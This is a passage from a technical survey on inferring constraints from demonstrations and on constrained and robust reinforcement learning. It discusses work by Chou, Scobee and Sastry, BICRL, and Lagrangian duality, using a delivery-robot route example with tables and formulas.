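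Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, use a likelihood that does remove hypotheses. Their demonstrator minimises something known, such as path length, subject to a constraint with unknown parameters $\theta$, such as the position and size of an obstacle. The likelihood is

$$P(D\mid\theta)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every demonstration is locally optimal under }\theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

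A trajectory is locally optimal if it obeys the constraints and no small change that also obeys them would improve it. Chou and colleagues check this with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints, and allow a small tolerance. If $\mathcal F$ is the set of parameters that pass, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta\mid D)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p(\theta)}{\int_{\mathcal F}p(\theta')\,d\theta'} & \text{if }\theta\in\mathcal F,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

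A hypothesis fails the test if it puts an obstacle where the demonstrator went, or if it leaves open the space the demonstrator went around, because a straighter path would then have been better. The hypotheses that pass keep their prior odds relative to each other.

$\mathcal F$ often contains infinitely many parameter values. In one of Chou and colleagues' illustrations, the obstacle is a single rectangle, and a demonstration plus two points known to be safe still leave its upper limits in both directions uncertain. Their algorithm maps $\mathcal F$ by finding the largest box of parameter values that all pass the test, setting it aside, and repeating until nothing is left. They prove that this recovers all of $\mathcal F$ in finite time if the forbidden region is a union of boxes.

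To compare the likelihoods, suppose the delivery robot sees one more person before it sets out, and this person takes the medium route. Let $\beta=0.5$, and suppose the routes are far enough apart that no small change turns one into another, so each permitted route is locally optimal. The table also includes an intermediate model, in which the demonstrator never breaks the rule but chooses noisily among the permitted routes.

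| Suspect route | Before | Constraint, zero-one | Constraint, noisy choice | Reward, noisy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.85 | 0.885 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| short | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| medium | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| long | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The zero-one likelihood learns only that the medium route is allowed. The two noisy models also treat the person's choice as a sign that something may be wrong with the short route, which offered more. (A zero-one test for global optimality would go further and conclude that the short route is certainly forbidden.)

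The last two columns differ only in the medium row, but this matters for worst-case planning, which ignores how probable a hypothesis is unless the probability is zero. In the reward version, the planner must still guard against a return of −12 on the medium route, so its best plan remains the equal mix. In the constraint version, every remaining hypothesis allows the medium route. More generally, if every demonstration that breaks a rule has zero likelihood, the demonstrated behavior satisfies every constraint left in the posterior. Reward learning with an exact posterior never provides this certainty. In practice, a method such as BROIL plans with a few thousand samples, so it would probably not draw a hypothesis with a probability of two in a million.

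This certainty means that one mistake by a demonstrator can permanently mislead the robot. Suppose the short route really is forbidden and the first person the robot sees takes it anyway. Both constraint models then set the probability of the correct hypothesis to zero, and no later demonstration can raise it. In the reward version, the probability that the short route is bad becomes tiny, but it can recover. If everyone afterwards takes the medium route, nine such trips are enough to make a bad short route more likely than no bad route.

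### Evidence from what the expert passed up

The intermediate model in the table comes from *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry. They assume that the reward is known, that actions have certain outcomes, and that the demonstrator takes a permitted trajectory $\xi$ with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward $R(\xi)$. If $C$ is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, then

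$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\quad\text{for permitted }\xi,\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi\text{ permitted by }C}e^{\beta R(\xi)} .$$

For $N$ independent demonstrations, any constraint set that permits all of them has likelihood

$$P(D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\xi\in D}e^{\beta R(\xi)} .$$

The product is the same for all these constraint sets, because the reward and the demonstrations are given. The only thing that distinguishes them is $Z(C)$. Forbidding a trajectory removes its term from this sum, which makes $Z(C)$ smaller and the likelihood higher. Let $q(C)$ be the probability that a demonstrator under no such constraint would have taken a trajectory that $C$ forbids. Then $Z(C)=(1-q(C))\,Z(\varnothing)$, and so

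$$\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid\varnothing)}=\left(\frac{1}{1-q(C)}\right)^{N}.$$

The most likely constraint is therefore the one with the largest $q(C)$ that doesn't contradict any demonstration. It forbids the attractive things that the expert could have done but didn't.

With $\beta=0.5$, a person free to use all three routes takes the short one 71% of the time and the long one 3.5% of the time. Seeing one person take the medium route multiplies the odds that the short route is forbidden, versus no route being forbidden, by 3.4. For the long route the factor is only 1.04. After five people take the medium route, the factors are about 450 and 1.2. Hardly anyone would take the long route even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations is very weak evidence that it is forbidden.

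This reasoning depends on the robot knowing the reward accurately. Suppose that the short route is full of potholes and returns 6 instead of 10. After seeing the five people avoid it, the robot should raise the odds of a prohibition by a factor of about 4. If it still believes the return is 10, it will raise them by a factor of 450, because it doesn't account for the potholes making the route less attractive.

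Scobee and Sastry's experiments also show that whether demonstrations reveal a constraint depends on whether the agent had reason to break it. In a nine-by-nine grid, simulated agents walked from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints on states, actions and terrain features, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban. For the same reason, missing the ban does no harm on this task, but it could on a task where the move is useful.

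In Scobee and Sastry's second experiment, sixteen volunteers walked to a goal around an obstacle, across a floor that the researchers divided into cells one foot wide. Scobee and Sastry first learned a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so they had direct evidence of what people would have done if it weren't there. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It left some of the obstacle's cells unmarked because the cells it did mark already made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells wrongly.

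### Where the prior decides

If nobody would have been tempted by something, $q(C)$ is close to zero and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The prior then determines the posterior probability of a ban, just as it determines the weight on lava in IRD.

Constraint learning is very sensitive to this because there are so many possible forbidden sets. If any set of state-action pairs can be forbidden, the maximum-likelihood solution is to forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do, because no demonstration contradicts that solution and it makes $Z(C)$ as small as possible. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only bans on single states, actions or features, and adding them one at a time until the fit improves by less than a threshold. After $i$ rounds, the chosen bans cover at least $1-((i-1)/i)^i$ of the probability that the best possible $i$ bans would cover, which is always more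 than 63%. The threshold acts much like a prior. With a very low threshold and fewer than ten demonstrations, the algorithm matched the observed behaviour closely, but many of its constraints were false.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to actions with uncertain outcomes. Its constraints permit an action if the chance of it leading directly to a given dangerous state is below some threshold, which the algorithm can also learn. The algorithm always chooses the strictest threshold that the demonstrations allow, because a stricter one rules out more alternatives. This repeats the bias towards prohibition on a smaller scale, since an expert who had no reason to take risks will look like one who refuses to take them.

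McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10% chance of slipping in another direction. The first three constraints it added greatly raised the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the gains fell off after the fourth. The fifth constraint was still correct, but the sixth was wrong. It lay on the boundary of the area the demonstrations covered, and the algorithm missed true constraints outside that area.

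The choice of prior matters just as much when the agent keeps a whole posterior instead of one best answer. If every possible forbidden set is equally likely beforehand, each state has an even chance of being forbidden, and a state the demonstrators would have had no reason to visit keeps that even chance however many demonstrations the agent sees. A flat prior over sets is therefore a strong claim about each state. A planner that had to satisfy every remaining hypothesis could visit only the states the demonstrators had visited, because one of those hypotheses is the trivial maximum-likelihood answer, which forbids all the others.

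### Posteriors over forbidden sets

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) introduced Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL), which infers a posterior over constraints, whereas earlier work had looked for a single best estimate. Liu and colleagues describe each hypothesis as a list that labels every state as forbidden or permitted, together with a number that sets the penalty for entering a forbidden state.

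Even 20 states give about a million possible lists, so the method draws samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo. It repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis, computes how probable the demonstrations would be under it, and uses that probability to decide whether to accept it. Computing this probability requires solving a planning problem for each proposal, using a softened version of the usual dynamic programming.

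Because the likelihood is a product over single decisions, BICRL can use fragments of trajectories, or even unconnected state-action pairs. Papadimitriou and colleagues also claim that it can learn from suboptimal demonstrations. A finite penalty helps, since it makes a demonstration that enters a forbidden state improbable instead of impossible. But it also means that demonstrated behaviour is no longer certain to be allowed. In that respect, BICRL's posterior is closer to a posterior over rewards than to the one that Chou and colleagues use.

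Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and leads to safer policies. They also mention that the posterior makes robust policy optimization possible. A hierarchical version saves computation by inferring constraints separately in different parts of the environment and then combining them. Liu and colleagues note that sampling forbidden sets is intractable when states are continuous, so most of the evidence for BICRL comes from discrete environments.

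Later methods represent the uncertainty more compactly:

- *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) applies the idea to features instead of states and learns from an expert's preferences between demonstrations. Each step of its sampler picks a feature at random, then changes either its yes-or-no label or its penalty weight. At the end it returns the single most probable combination.
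- Variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning, a 2023 method in Liu and colleagues' survey, gives each state-action pair a permissibility score between 0 and 1, and represents the uncertainty about that score with a Beta distribution. A neural network outputs the distribution's two parameters, so the method can handle continuous states.
- *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that such methods usually end by returning the mean constraint as a point estimate. It instead asks the user for a confidence level and aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that confidence.

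The third method replaces the mean of the Beta distribution with a low quantile. For example, Beta(4, 1) and Beta(40, 10) both have a mean of 0.8, but the second reflects much more data. At 95% confidence, the first scores 0.47 and the second about 0.70. A trajectory that the demonstrations cover poorly therefore counts as less permissible than a well-covered one with the same mean. Liu and colleagues add that the same calculation can be used to decide when enough demonstrations have been collected. The stated confidence is reliable only if the network that produces the distribution's two parameters is reliable.

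### Averaging hypotheses

A planner that maximizes mean return can replace a posterior over rewards with its average, $\bar r=\sum_i p_i r_i$, which is itself a reward function. Returns are linear in the reward, so the best policy for $\bar r$ also has the best mean return over the posterior. In the three-route example, $\bar r=(8,\,7.2,\,3.8)$.

Averaging the cost vectors of the constraint version gives $(0.10,\,0.04,\,0.01)$. These are the probabilities that each route is forbidden, but they don't form a forbidden set. The planner has to turn them into a rule somehow, and the obvious ways give very different rules:

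- It can require the average cost to be zero. Costs can't cancel, so the policy must avoid everything that any hypothesis forbids. This is the same as worst-case planning, and here it rules out every route.
- It can round each probability to 0 or 1. All three are below one half, so the robot may take any route, just as it could if it planned with the most probable hypothesis.
- It can set a positive limit on the average cost. A limit of 0.05 allows the robot to take the medium route every time, or the short route on a minority of trips.

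A planner that averages over uncertain rewards is neutral towards risk. If it averages over uncertain hard constraints, it can be as cautious as possible or not cautious at all, depending on how it uses the average.

The average also loses information about how prohibitions depend on each other. Suppose exactly one of two bridges is closed, and it is equally likely to be either one. The average is 0.5 for each bridge, the same as if each had been closed independently with probability 0.5. A plan that crosses both bridges is certain to break a prohibition if exactly one is closed, but has only a 75% chance of breaking one if the closures are independent. Averaging rewards loses the same kind of information, but the mean return doesn't depend on it.

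### The zero point of a constraint

Hard constraints don't need the reference point that worst-case planning over rewards does. Each hypothesis already sets the zero point, because zero cost means permitted and positive cost means forbidden. The scale doesn't matter, since multiplying the cost by ten leaves the same policies with zero cost. A planner can therefore compare hard constraints from different hypotheses without first choosing a common zero or unit.

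Budgeted constraints are less fortunate, because a learned cost has no meaning apart from its limit. If the short route is the suspect, the following three rules all allow it on at most one trip in twenty:

| Cost of short, medium, long | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.15 |

Demonstrations cannot distinguish these rules, because the rules permit exactly the same policies. Liu and colleagues' definition of a hard constraint reflects the same freedom. It sets the limit at the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, which is zero only by convention.

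The freedom is harmless as long as the planner keeps each cost with its limit and checks each hypothesis separately, but it distorts the result if the planner averages the hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis puts a cost of 1 on the short route with a limit of 0.05, and an equally probable one puts a cost of 10 on the medium route with a limit of 0.5. Each allows its route on at most 5% of trips. Their average has costs of 0.5 and 5 and a limit of 0.275, so it allows the short route on 55% of trips but the medium route on only 5.5%. Dividing every cost by its limit before averaging removes this distortion, provided that the limits are positive and the costs share a zero point.

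### When no hypothesis fits the data

A zero-one likelihood can reject every hypothesis under consideration, which leaves no posterior to plan with. This happened in one of Chou and colleagues' experiments, where a simulated seven-joint robot arm next to a storage rack had to move from below a shelf to above it. The arm started with two demonstrations and the assumption that the forbidden region was a single box, described by six numbers.

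The demonstrations showed that part of the shelf was certainly an obstacle and left the rest uncertain. The arm planned a path around the uncertain region and hit a box on the lower shelf that was not in its model. Its contact sensing could detect only that some point on the end of the arm was touching something. The algorithm therefore recorded that at least one of 300 points there was forbidden and that points along the path so far were safe. No single box could explain the demonstrations, the contact and the safe points together.

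The algorithm responded by allowing two boxes, described by twelve numbers. It found the parameters that fitted all the data, drew 100 new samples, and planned a path that stayed further from the rack. The arm reached the goal after moving its joints a total distance of 8.19 radians. Chou and colleagues compared this with two other planners on the same task:

| Planner | Total joint movement (radians) |
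|---|---|
| demonstrations and box model | 8.19 |
| neither demonstrations nor box model | 18.24 |
| optimistic, replans after each collision | 143.31 |

The optimistic planner assumed that any movement was safe until it failed. It did badly because it didn't use the fact that a collision in one place makes a collision nearby more likely, so it had to try far more movements. The second planner had to hit the shelf several more times to locate it well enough. But it lacked both the demonstrations and the assumption that obstacles are boxes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the demonstrations alone were worth. The numbers also come from a single task.

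The empty set of hypotheses was useful because it showed that the model was wrong. A noisy reward likelihood gives no such signal. If every candidate reward function fits the data badly, Bayes' rule still rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and the posterior may concentrate on whichever fits least badly. Detecting the problem would require a separate check of whether even the best hypothesis makes the data improbable.

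However, the signal came only after the collision. Until then, many single-box hypotheses fitted the data, but all of them wrongly assumed there was only one box, so even a plan that satisfied every one of them could have hit the second. It is also impossible to tell from an empty set alone whether the model is missing an obstacle or the data contain an error, such as a faulty sensor reading or a careless demonstration. If the data are wrong, adding another box would fit the error instead of correcting it.

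## Replacing a constraint with a penalty

A sceptic could object that the two versions of the three-route example are the same problem, because a hard constraint is just a reward function with a very large penalty. The robot could convert each candidate constraint into a reward, $r_i=r_0-M\,c_i$, and use BROIL or any other planner for uncertain rewards. The reward version of the example already does this with $M=20$, so perhaps the two versions differ only because 20 is too small.

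### Raising the penalty

For a planner that maximises the mean, the short route has value $10-0.10M$, the medium route $8-0.04M$ and the long route $4-0.01M$. Switching from short to medium lowers the return by 2 and the probability of a violation by 0.06, so the planner prefers the medium route to the short one once $0.06M>2$, or $M>33.3$. Switching from medium to long lowers the return by another 4 and the probability by another 0.03, so it prefers the long route once $M>133.3$.

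| Penalty $M$ | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **8** | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 5 | **6** | 3.5 |
| 200 | −10 | 0 | **2** |
| 10,000 | −990 | −392 | **−96** |

For any finite $M$ above 133, the planner takes the long route, because that route is the least likely to be forbidden. If the robot instead had to satisfy every hypothesis as a hard constraint, no plan would exist, since each route is forbidden under one of them. The penalty planner's output doesn't show this, because it has the same form whether the chosen route is certainly allowed or only the least likely of the three to be forbidden. A score of −96 might make an engineer suspicious, but a very slow permitted route could score the same. Making $M$ infinite doesn't help, because every route then scores minus infinity, so the planner can't rank them by safety.

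Suppose the robot may also cancel the delivery, for a return of 0, and knows that cancelling is allowed. It then cancels once $M$ exceeds $4/0.01=400$. If the probability that the long route is forbidden were 0.001, $M$ would have to exceed 4,000. A penalty that enforces every hypothesis has to grow as the least probable hypothesis becomes less probable, whereas a requirement to satisfy all of them does not depend on their probabilities.

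When a penalty is combined with worst-case planning, the plan with the best worst case for every $M$ above 10 is an equal mix of all three routes, which guarantees a value of $(22-M)/3$. This is a poor choice for a hard constraint, because the mix breaks the rule whichever route is forbidden. It satisfies the true constraint only if no route is forbidden, which has probability 0.85. Always taking the short route satisfies the constraint with probability 0.90, and always taking the long route does so with probability 0.99.

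### Unequal mistakes

The sceptic can reply that a penalty at least represents how bad each kind of mistake is, which a yes-or-no rule does not. Suppose the robot must choose between the short route and another that returns 8 and is certainly allowed.

| | Short route is allowed | Short route is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| take the short route | 10 | $10-M$ |
| take the other route | 8 | 8 |

Treating an allowed route as forbidden costs a detour, here 2. Treating a forbidden route as allowed costs $M$, less the 2 that the robot saves by not taking the detour. If the short route is forbidden with probability $p$, the options are equally good when $10-pM=8$. For a detour that costs $\Delta$, the break-even probability is

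$$p^*=\frac{\Delta}{M}.$$

With a detour of 2, the robot should avoid the short route at any probability above 10% if $M=20$, above 1% if $M=200$, and above 0.1% if $M=2{,}000$. (In the three-route example, the medium route is also suspect, so what counts is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.06.)

As long as some route remains open, the robot can lose at most 6 by being too cautious, the difference between the best and the worst route. The penalty $M$ has no such upper limit. This asymmetry is a good reason to lean towards caution, but how far to lean depends on $M$, and the robot needs some way to obtain its value.

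Demonstrations are a poor source for the value of $M$. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood doesn't contain $M$, because it gives forbidden trajectories zero probability. A noisy likelihood with a finite penalty does contain $M$, but large values are almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose that the short route is forbidden and that $\beta=0.5$, as before. A demonstrator who feels a penalty of 20 takes the short route about once in 9,200 trips, and one who feels a penalty of 2,000 practically never takes it. The robot would have to watch about 6,400 trips, none of them by the short route, before the odds in favour of the larger penalty doubled. Yet the choice between these values decides whether the robot should take the short route or the long one. Any method that infers a penalty from demonstrations alone, as BICRL does, has the same difficulty, so its estimates of large penalties depend mostly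 on the prior.

### Multipliers as prices

Optimisation theory suggests another source for $M$, which is to calculate it from the constraint. Take one known constraint with a limit $d$ on expected cost. The Lagrangian charges the policy $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the limit and credits it with $\lambda$ for each unit below:

$$L(u,\lambda)=u^{\mathsf T}r-\lambda\,(u^{\mathsf T}c-d),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

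The penalty weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy can reach, whether or not it respects the limit, and let $P^*$ be the best return among policies that do respect it. Then $g(\lambda)$ is at least $P^*$, because the penalty term subtracts nothing from the return of a policy that respects the limit and may add to it. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes $g(\lambda)$. The difference between this minimum and $P^*$ is the duality gap, and strong duality holds when the gap is zero.

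Suppose the robot knows that the short route is the restricted one, with a limit of 0.05. The best plan is to take the short route on 5% of trips and the medium route on the rest, for a return of $0.5+7.6=8.1$. The dual function is

$$g(\lambda)=\max(10-\lambda,\;8)+0.05\lambda .$$

The dual function falls until $\lambda=2$ and rises afterwards. Its minimum is 8.1, so there is no duality gap. The multiplier is also the rate at which the return increases with the limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 would add 0.02 to the return.

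However, knowing the right penalty weight isn't enough to determine which route the robot should take. At $\lambda=2$, the short and medium routes score the same, so a planner that uses only the penalized score might take the short route on every trip. It always takes the short route when $\lambda$ is below 2 and never when $\lambda$ is above 2, so no fixed weight makes the 5% plan the unique best one. More generally, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) points out that there is no straightforward relation between a penalty weight and how well the resulting policy meets the requirement. It argues that choosing the weights by hand amounts to designing a single reward function that encodes every requirement at once, which is the difficult task that constraints were supposed to avoid. Primal-dual algorithms therefore adjust the weight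 during learning, raising it when the current policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit.

Paternain and colleagues prove that strong duality holds for constrained reinforcement learning whenever rewards are bounded and Slater's condition is met. This was not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy. Their proof uses occupancy measures, in which returns and costs are linear. The average of two policies' occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some third policy. If the two policies satisfy different limits, the third achieves the average of their returns and satisfies the average of their limits. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limits, which together with Slater's condition rules out a duality gap.

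The result holds approximately when a neural network represents the policy. If the network can approximate every policy to within $\epsilon$, the normalised occupancy measures of a policy and its approximation differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and a sufficiently expressive network makes the resulting loss as small as desired. Paternain and colleagues conclude that varying the penalty weights gives the same set of trade-offs as varying the constraint limits. This supports the sceptic, but only where Slater's condition applies.

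### A hard constraint has no slack

Slater's condition requires at least one policy to satisfy every constraint with slack. For a single constraint, this means that some policy satisfies $u^{\mathsf T}c\le d-\zeta$ for some slack $\zeta>0$. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the assumption as mild because, if the problem is known to be feasible, loosening the limit slightly guarantees that the condition holds.

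For a hard constraint, this remedy changes the problem. The limit is zero and costs can't be negative, so no policy has an expected cost below the limit, and loosening the limit permits some of the cost that the constraint was meant to prohibit. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) remarks that a policy with slack usually exists when the problem has no equality constraints. A zero limit on a non-negative cost is equivalent to an equality constraint, since it requires the cost to be exactly zero.

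The reason for wanting slack is that it keeps the multiplier from being too large. Suppose a policy $\hat u$ has slack $\zeta$. At the best multiplier $\lambda^*$, its score is at least $\hat u^{\mathsf T}r+\lambda^*\zeta$, and this can't exceed $g(\lambda^*)$, which equals $P^*$ by strong duality. Rearranging gives

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{P^*-\hat u^{\mathsf T}r}{\zeta}.$$

In the example with a limit of 0.05, always taking the medium route has slack 0.05 and returns 8, so the bound is $0.1/0.05=2$, which happens to be exact. Published bounds are looser because they must hold for every problem. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) bounds the sum of the multipliers by $1/\zeta$ in its own units, where $\zeta$ is the slack. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) uses the bound $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. With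 $\gamma=0.9$, this is 200 when the slack is 0.1 and 20,000 when it is 0.001. With no slack, neither bound gives any information.

Some algorithms that promise zero violation need slack too. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) tightens the limit slightly during learning so that the policy stays within the original limit despite learning errors. The proof shows that the tightened problem has a solution by mixing the best policy with a small share of one that has slack. This doesn't work for a hard constraint, because its limit of zero can't be tightened and no policy has slack.

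### When a finite penalty is exact

A hard constraint can still have an exact penalty without Slater's condition. With finitely many states and actions and known transitions, planning under a constraint is a linear program, and strong duality holds for any feasible linear program with a bounded objective. If the short route is forbidden outright, the dual function becomes $\max(10-\lambda,\,8)$. This equals the correct value, 8, for every $\lambda \ge 2$, so the optimal multipliers have no upper bound.

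For any penalty above 2, the medium route is also the unique best plan. So a penalty alone can select the right policy for a known hard constraint, which it couldn't do for the 5% budget.

The general rule follows from the fact that a penalised MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic, and a finite problem has only finitely many of these. A penalty enforces the constraint if it makes every deterministic policy that breaks the rule score less than $P^*$:

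$$M>\max_{\pi:\,u_\pi^{\mathsf T}c>0}\;\frac{u_\pi^{\mathsf T}r-P^*}{u_\pi^{\mathsf T}c}.$$

The numerator is what the policy gains by breaking the rule, and the denominator is the size of the violation. If the maximum is negative, no policy gains by breaking the rule, so no penalty is needed.

So for a known, feasible constraint in a finite problem, the sceptic is right that some large enough number will do. But the number depends on the details:

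| Situation | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| short route forbidden | 2 |
| medium or long route forbidden | 0 |
| short route forbidden, medium route closed by roadworks | 6 |
| short route forbidden, urgent parcel makes it worth 100 | 92 |
| path beside a forbidden lawn gains 2, with a 1% chance of sliding onto it | 200 |

A penalty of 20 works in the first three situations. In the fourth, the robot takes the forbidden route, and in the last it risks sliding onto the lawn. A hard constraint needs no adjustment when the parcel becomes urgent. Because the penalty needed depends on the situation, a reward correction learned in one environment may fail in another.

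The table also shows why the thresholds of 33 and 133 were so much higher than 2. A penalty of 2 is enough to keep the robot off the short route if it knows the route is forbidden. If the probability that the route is forbidden is only 0.10, the expected penalty is 0.2, and the risk on the medium route offsets some of that.

With continuous actions, a finite penalty may fail to enforce even a single known constraint. Suppose a robot can cut across the corner of a forbidden lawn, and that going $x$ metres onto the grass adds $\sqrt{x}$ to its return and incurs a penalty of $Mx$. The best distance is $x=1/(4M^2)$, which shrinks as $M$ grows but is never zero, so the robot still goes onto the grass under any finite penalty.

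### Uncertain dynamics and uncertain costs

Uncertainty can also make duality fail, depending on what the agent is uncertain about. Research on robust constrained reinforcement learning usually assumes uncertain transitions. The policy must meet its limits under every transition function in some set, and it maximises its worst-case return over the same set. Wang and colleagues found an example in which the occupancy measures that policies produce, each under its own worst-case transitions, do not form a convex set. This invalidates the usual proof of strong duality, but does not show that there is a duality gap.

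*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a gap. The example has two states and two actions, and can be pictured as a machine that is either working, which earns 1 per step, or charging, which earns nothing. While working, the machine can carry on or try to charge, and an attempt succeeds with a probability $q$ that may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. After one step of charging, it always goes back to work. The constraint is that the expected discounted number of charging steps must be at least $\rho$.

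Charging is worst at $q=0.25$, when attempts rarely succeed, and earnings are lowest at $q=0.75$, when the machine spends more time away from work. The robust problem takes the worst value for each separately, even though no single value of $q$ is the worst for both.

Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for $\gamma=0.5$ and $\rho=1$. That figure can't be right, because no policy satisfies the constraint at $\rho=1$. Even a machine that always tries to charge has a worst-case total of only 2/9. But the theorem doesn't depend on that choice of $\rho$. At $\rho=0.1$, which is feasible, the paper's formulas give a best worst-case return of about 1.727 and a dual value of about 1.755, which leaves a small but nonzero gap of 0.027.

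The gap arises because stationary policies exclude plans in which the machine tosses a biased coin before it starts. In one such plan, with probability 0.45 the machine tries to charge whenever it is working, and otherwise it never tries. This plan meets the limit and earns 1.755 in the worst case, the same as the dual value. If $q$ were known, some stationary policy would have the same occupancy measure as the coin toss. That policy tries to charge 37% of the time while working at $q=0.75$, but 42% of the time at $q=0.25$, so no single stationary policy can replace the coin toss at both values. Ma and colleagues note that Zhang and others had already restored strong duality in 2024 by allowing a random choice among deterministic policies at the start, but regard this as a different problem from the standard one.

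Ma and colleagues propose an alternative that uses no multipliers. When the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, their algorithm updates the policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise it updates the policy to increase the reward, and it keeps track of the best acceptable policy so far. The guarantee is approximate because the tolerance and the loss of return both include a term that grows with the size of the uncertainty set.

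If $q$ is known, as it is for an agent that knows how the world works but not what people forbid, the gap in the example disappears. All the hypotheses share one set of occupancy measures, and each candidate cost function adds one linear inequality. With finitely many hypotheses, finding a plan that satisfies every candidate constraint is still a linear program, even if the rewards are also uncertain and the planner maximises the worst case. The 2025 counterexample therefore does not apply to uncertainty about constraints alone. For the same reason, BROIL did not need rectangularity.

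What duality can't do is repair an infeasible problem. If the delivery robot must satisfy all three prohibitions, with a separate multiplier for each, the dual function is

$$g(\lambda)=\max(10-\lambda_S,\;8-\lambda_M,\;4-\lambda_L).$$

Raising all three multipliers together lowers it without limit, so there is no best set of penalties. An algorithm that adjusts its multipliers would keep raising them, which could alert an engineer that something was wrong. But some algorithms cap the multiplier, as Wang and colleagues do at the bound derived from Slater's condition, and the engineer would then not see it keep rising.

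### When violations come in degrees

Many rules are not absolute, although the sceptic's opponent has so far assumed that they are. A limit on a delivery robot's noise or battery use is a budget, and the multiplier then measures how much more reward the robot could earn if the limit were loosened slightly. Prohibitions can also differ in severity. Dimitris Papadimitriou and Daniel Brown's *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* gives the example of a car that should avoid both pedestrians and tree branches. If the road is blocked and the car has to hit one or the other, a planner given only the fact that both are forbidden has no basis for choosing the branches.

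The method therefore treats every constraint as a penalty and tries to learn its size from a ranking of groups of demonstrations, for example good, bad and very bad. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of such comparisons, gives a preference a higher probability when the difference in reward is larger. Once the difference is large enough, the model predicts the ranking with near certainty, so a person who always ranks a good trajectory above a bad one gives little information about the size of the difference. Large penalties were hard to tell apart in demonstrations for the same reason.

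Papadimitriou and Brown respond by asking the expert for more information. If $\bar R_i$ is the average reward per step of demonstration $i$, the probability that the expert prefers $i$ to $j$ becomes

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar R_i-m}}{e^{\beta\bar R_i-m}+e^{\beta\bar R_j}} .$$

The margin $m$ increases the difference in reward needed for a preference to count as well explained. The expert describes how the gaps between groups compare, rather than supplying $m$ directly, and the method tries different margins until the inferred rewards match that description.

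In one experiment, a simulated point moved towards a goal past two restricted regions, with true penalties of 10 and 100. Given 60 demonstrations in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad), the method without margins correctly identified which features were constraints but did not accurately estimate how much worse the second region was. The estimates improved significantly when the simulated expert also stated that the gap between bad and very bad demonstrations was about four times the gap between good and bad ones. A similar test used a simulated robot arm with penalties of 20 and 100.

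Two standard simulated running tasks also tested whether the method could locate an unknown boundary. The baseline was inverse constraint learning (ICL), which infers soft constraints but not their severity.

| Task | Method | Mean squared error of boundary | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | preference-based | 0.073 | 3,298 |
| HalfCheetah | ICL | 69.74 | 20,650 |
| Ant | preference-based | 0.20 | 3,165 |
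| Ant | ICL | 103.37 | 22,703 |

The difference in accuracy is very large, but the methods received different evidence. The preference-based method received 100 demonstrations labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while ICL received 200 good ones, some of which crossed the boundary. Labelled violations give a lot of information about where a boundary is. The severity experiments have a different weakness, because the expert's statements about the gaps came from the true penalties. These experiments show that the method can use information about severity, but not whether people can give it accurately.

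Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, go further and replace the line between safe and unsafe with a continuous measure of risk. A robot carrying a cup of water, for instance, should keep further from a laptop than from a cereal box. For a pair of objects $\phi$ at distance $d$, they define the viability

$$v(d,\phi)=P(\hat d<d\mid\text{safe},\phi)\;P(\text{safe}\mid\phi),$$

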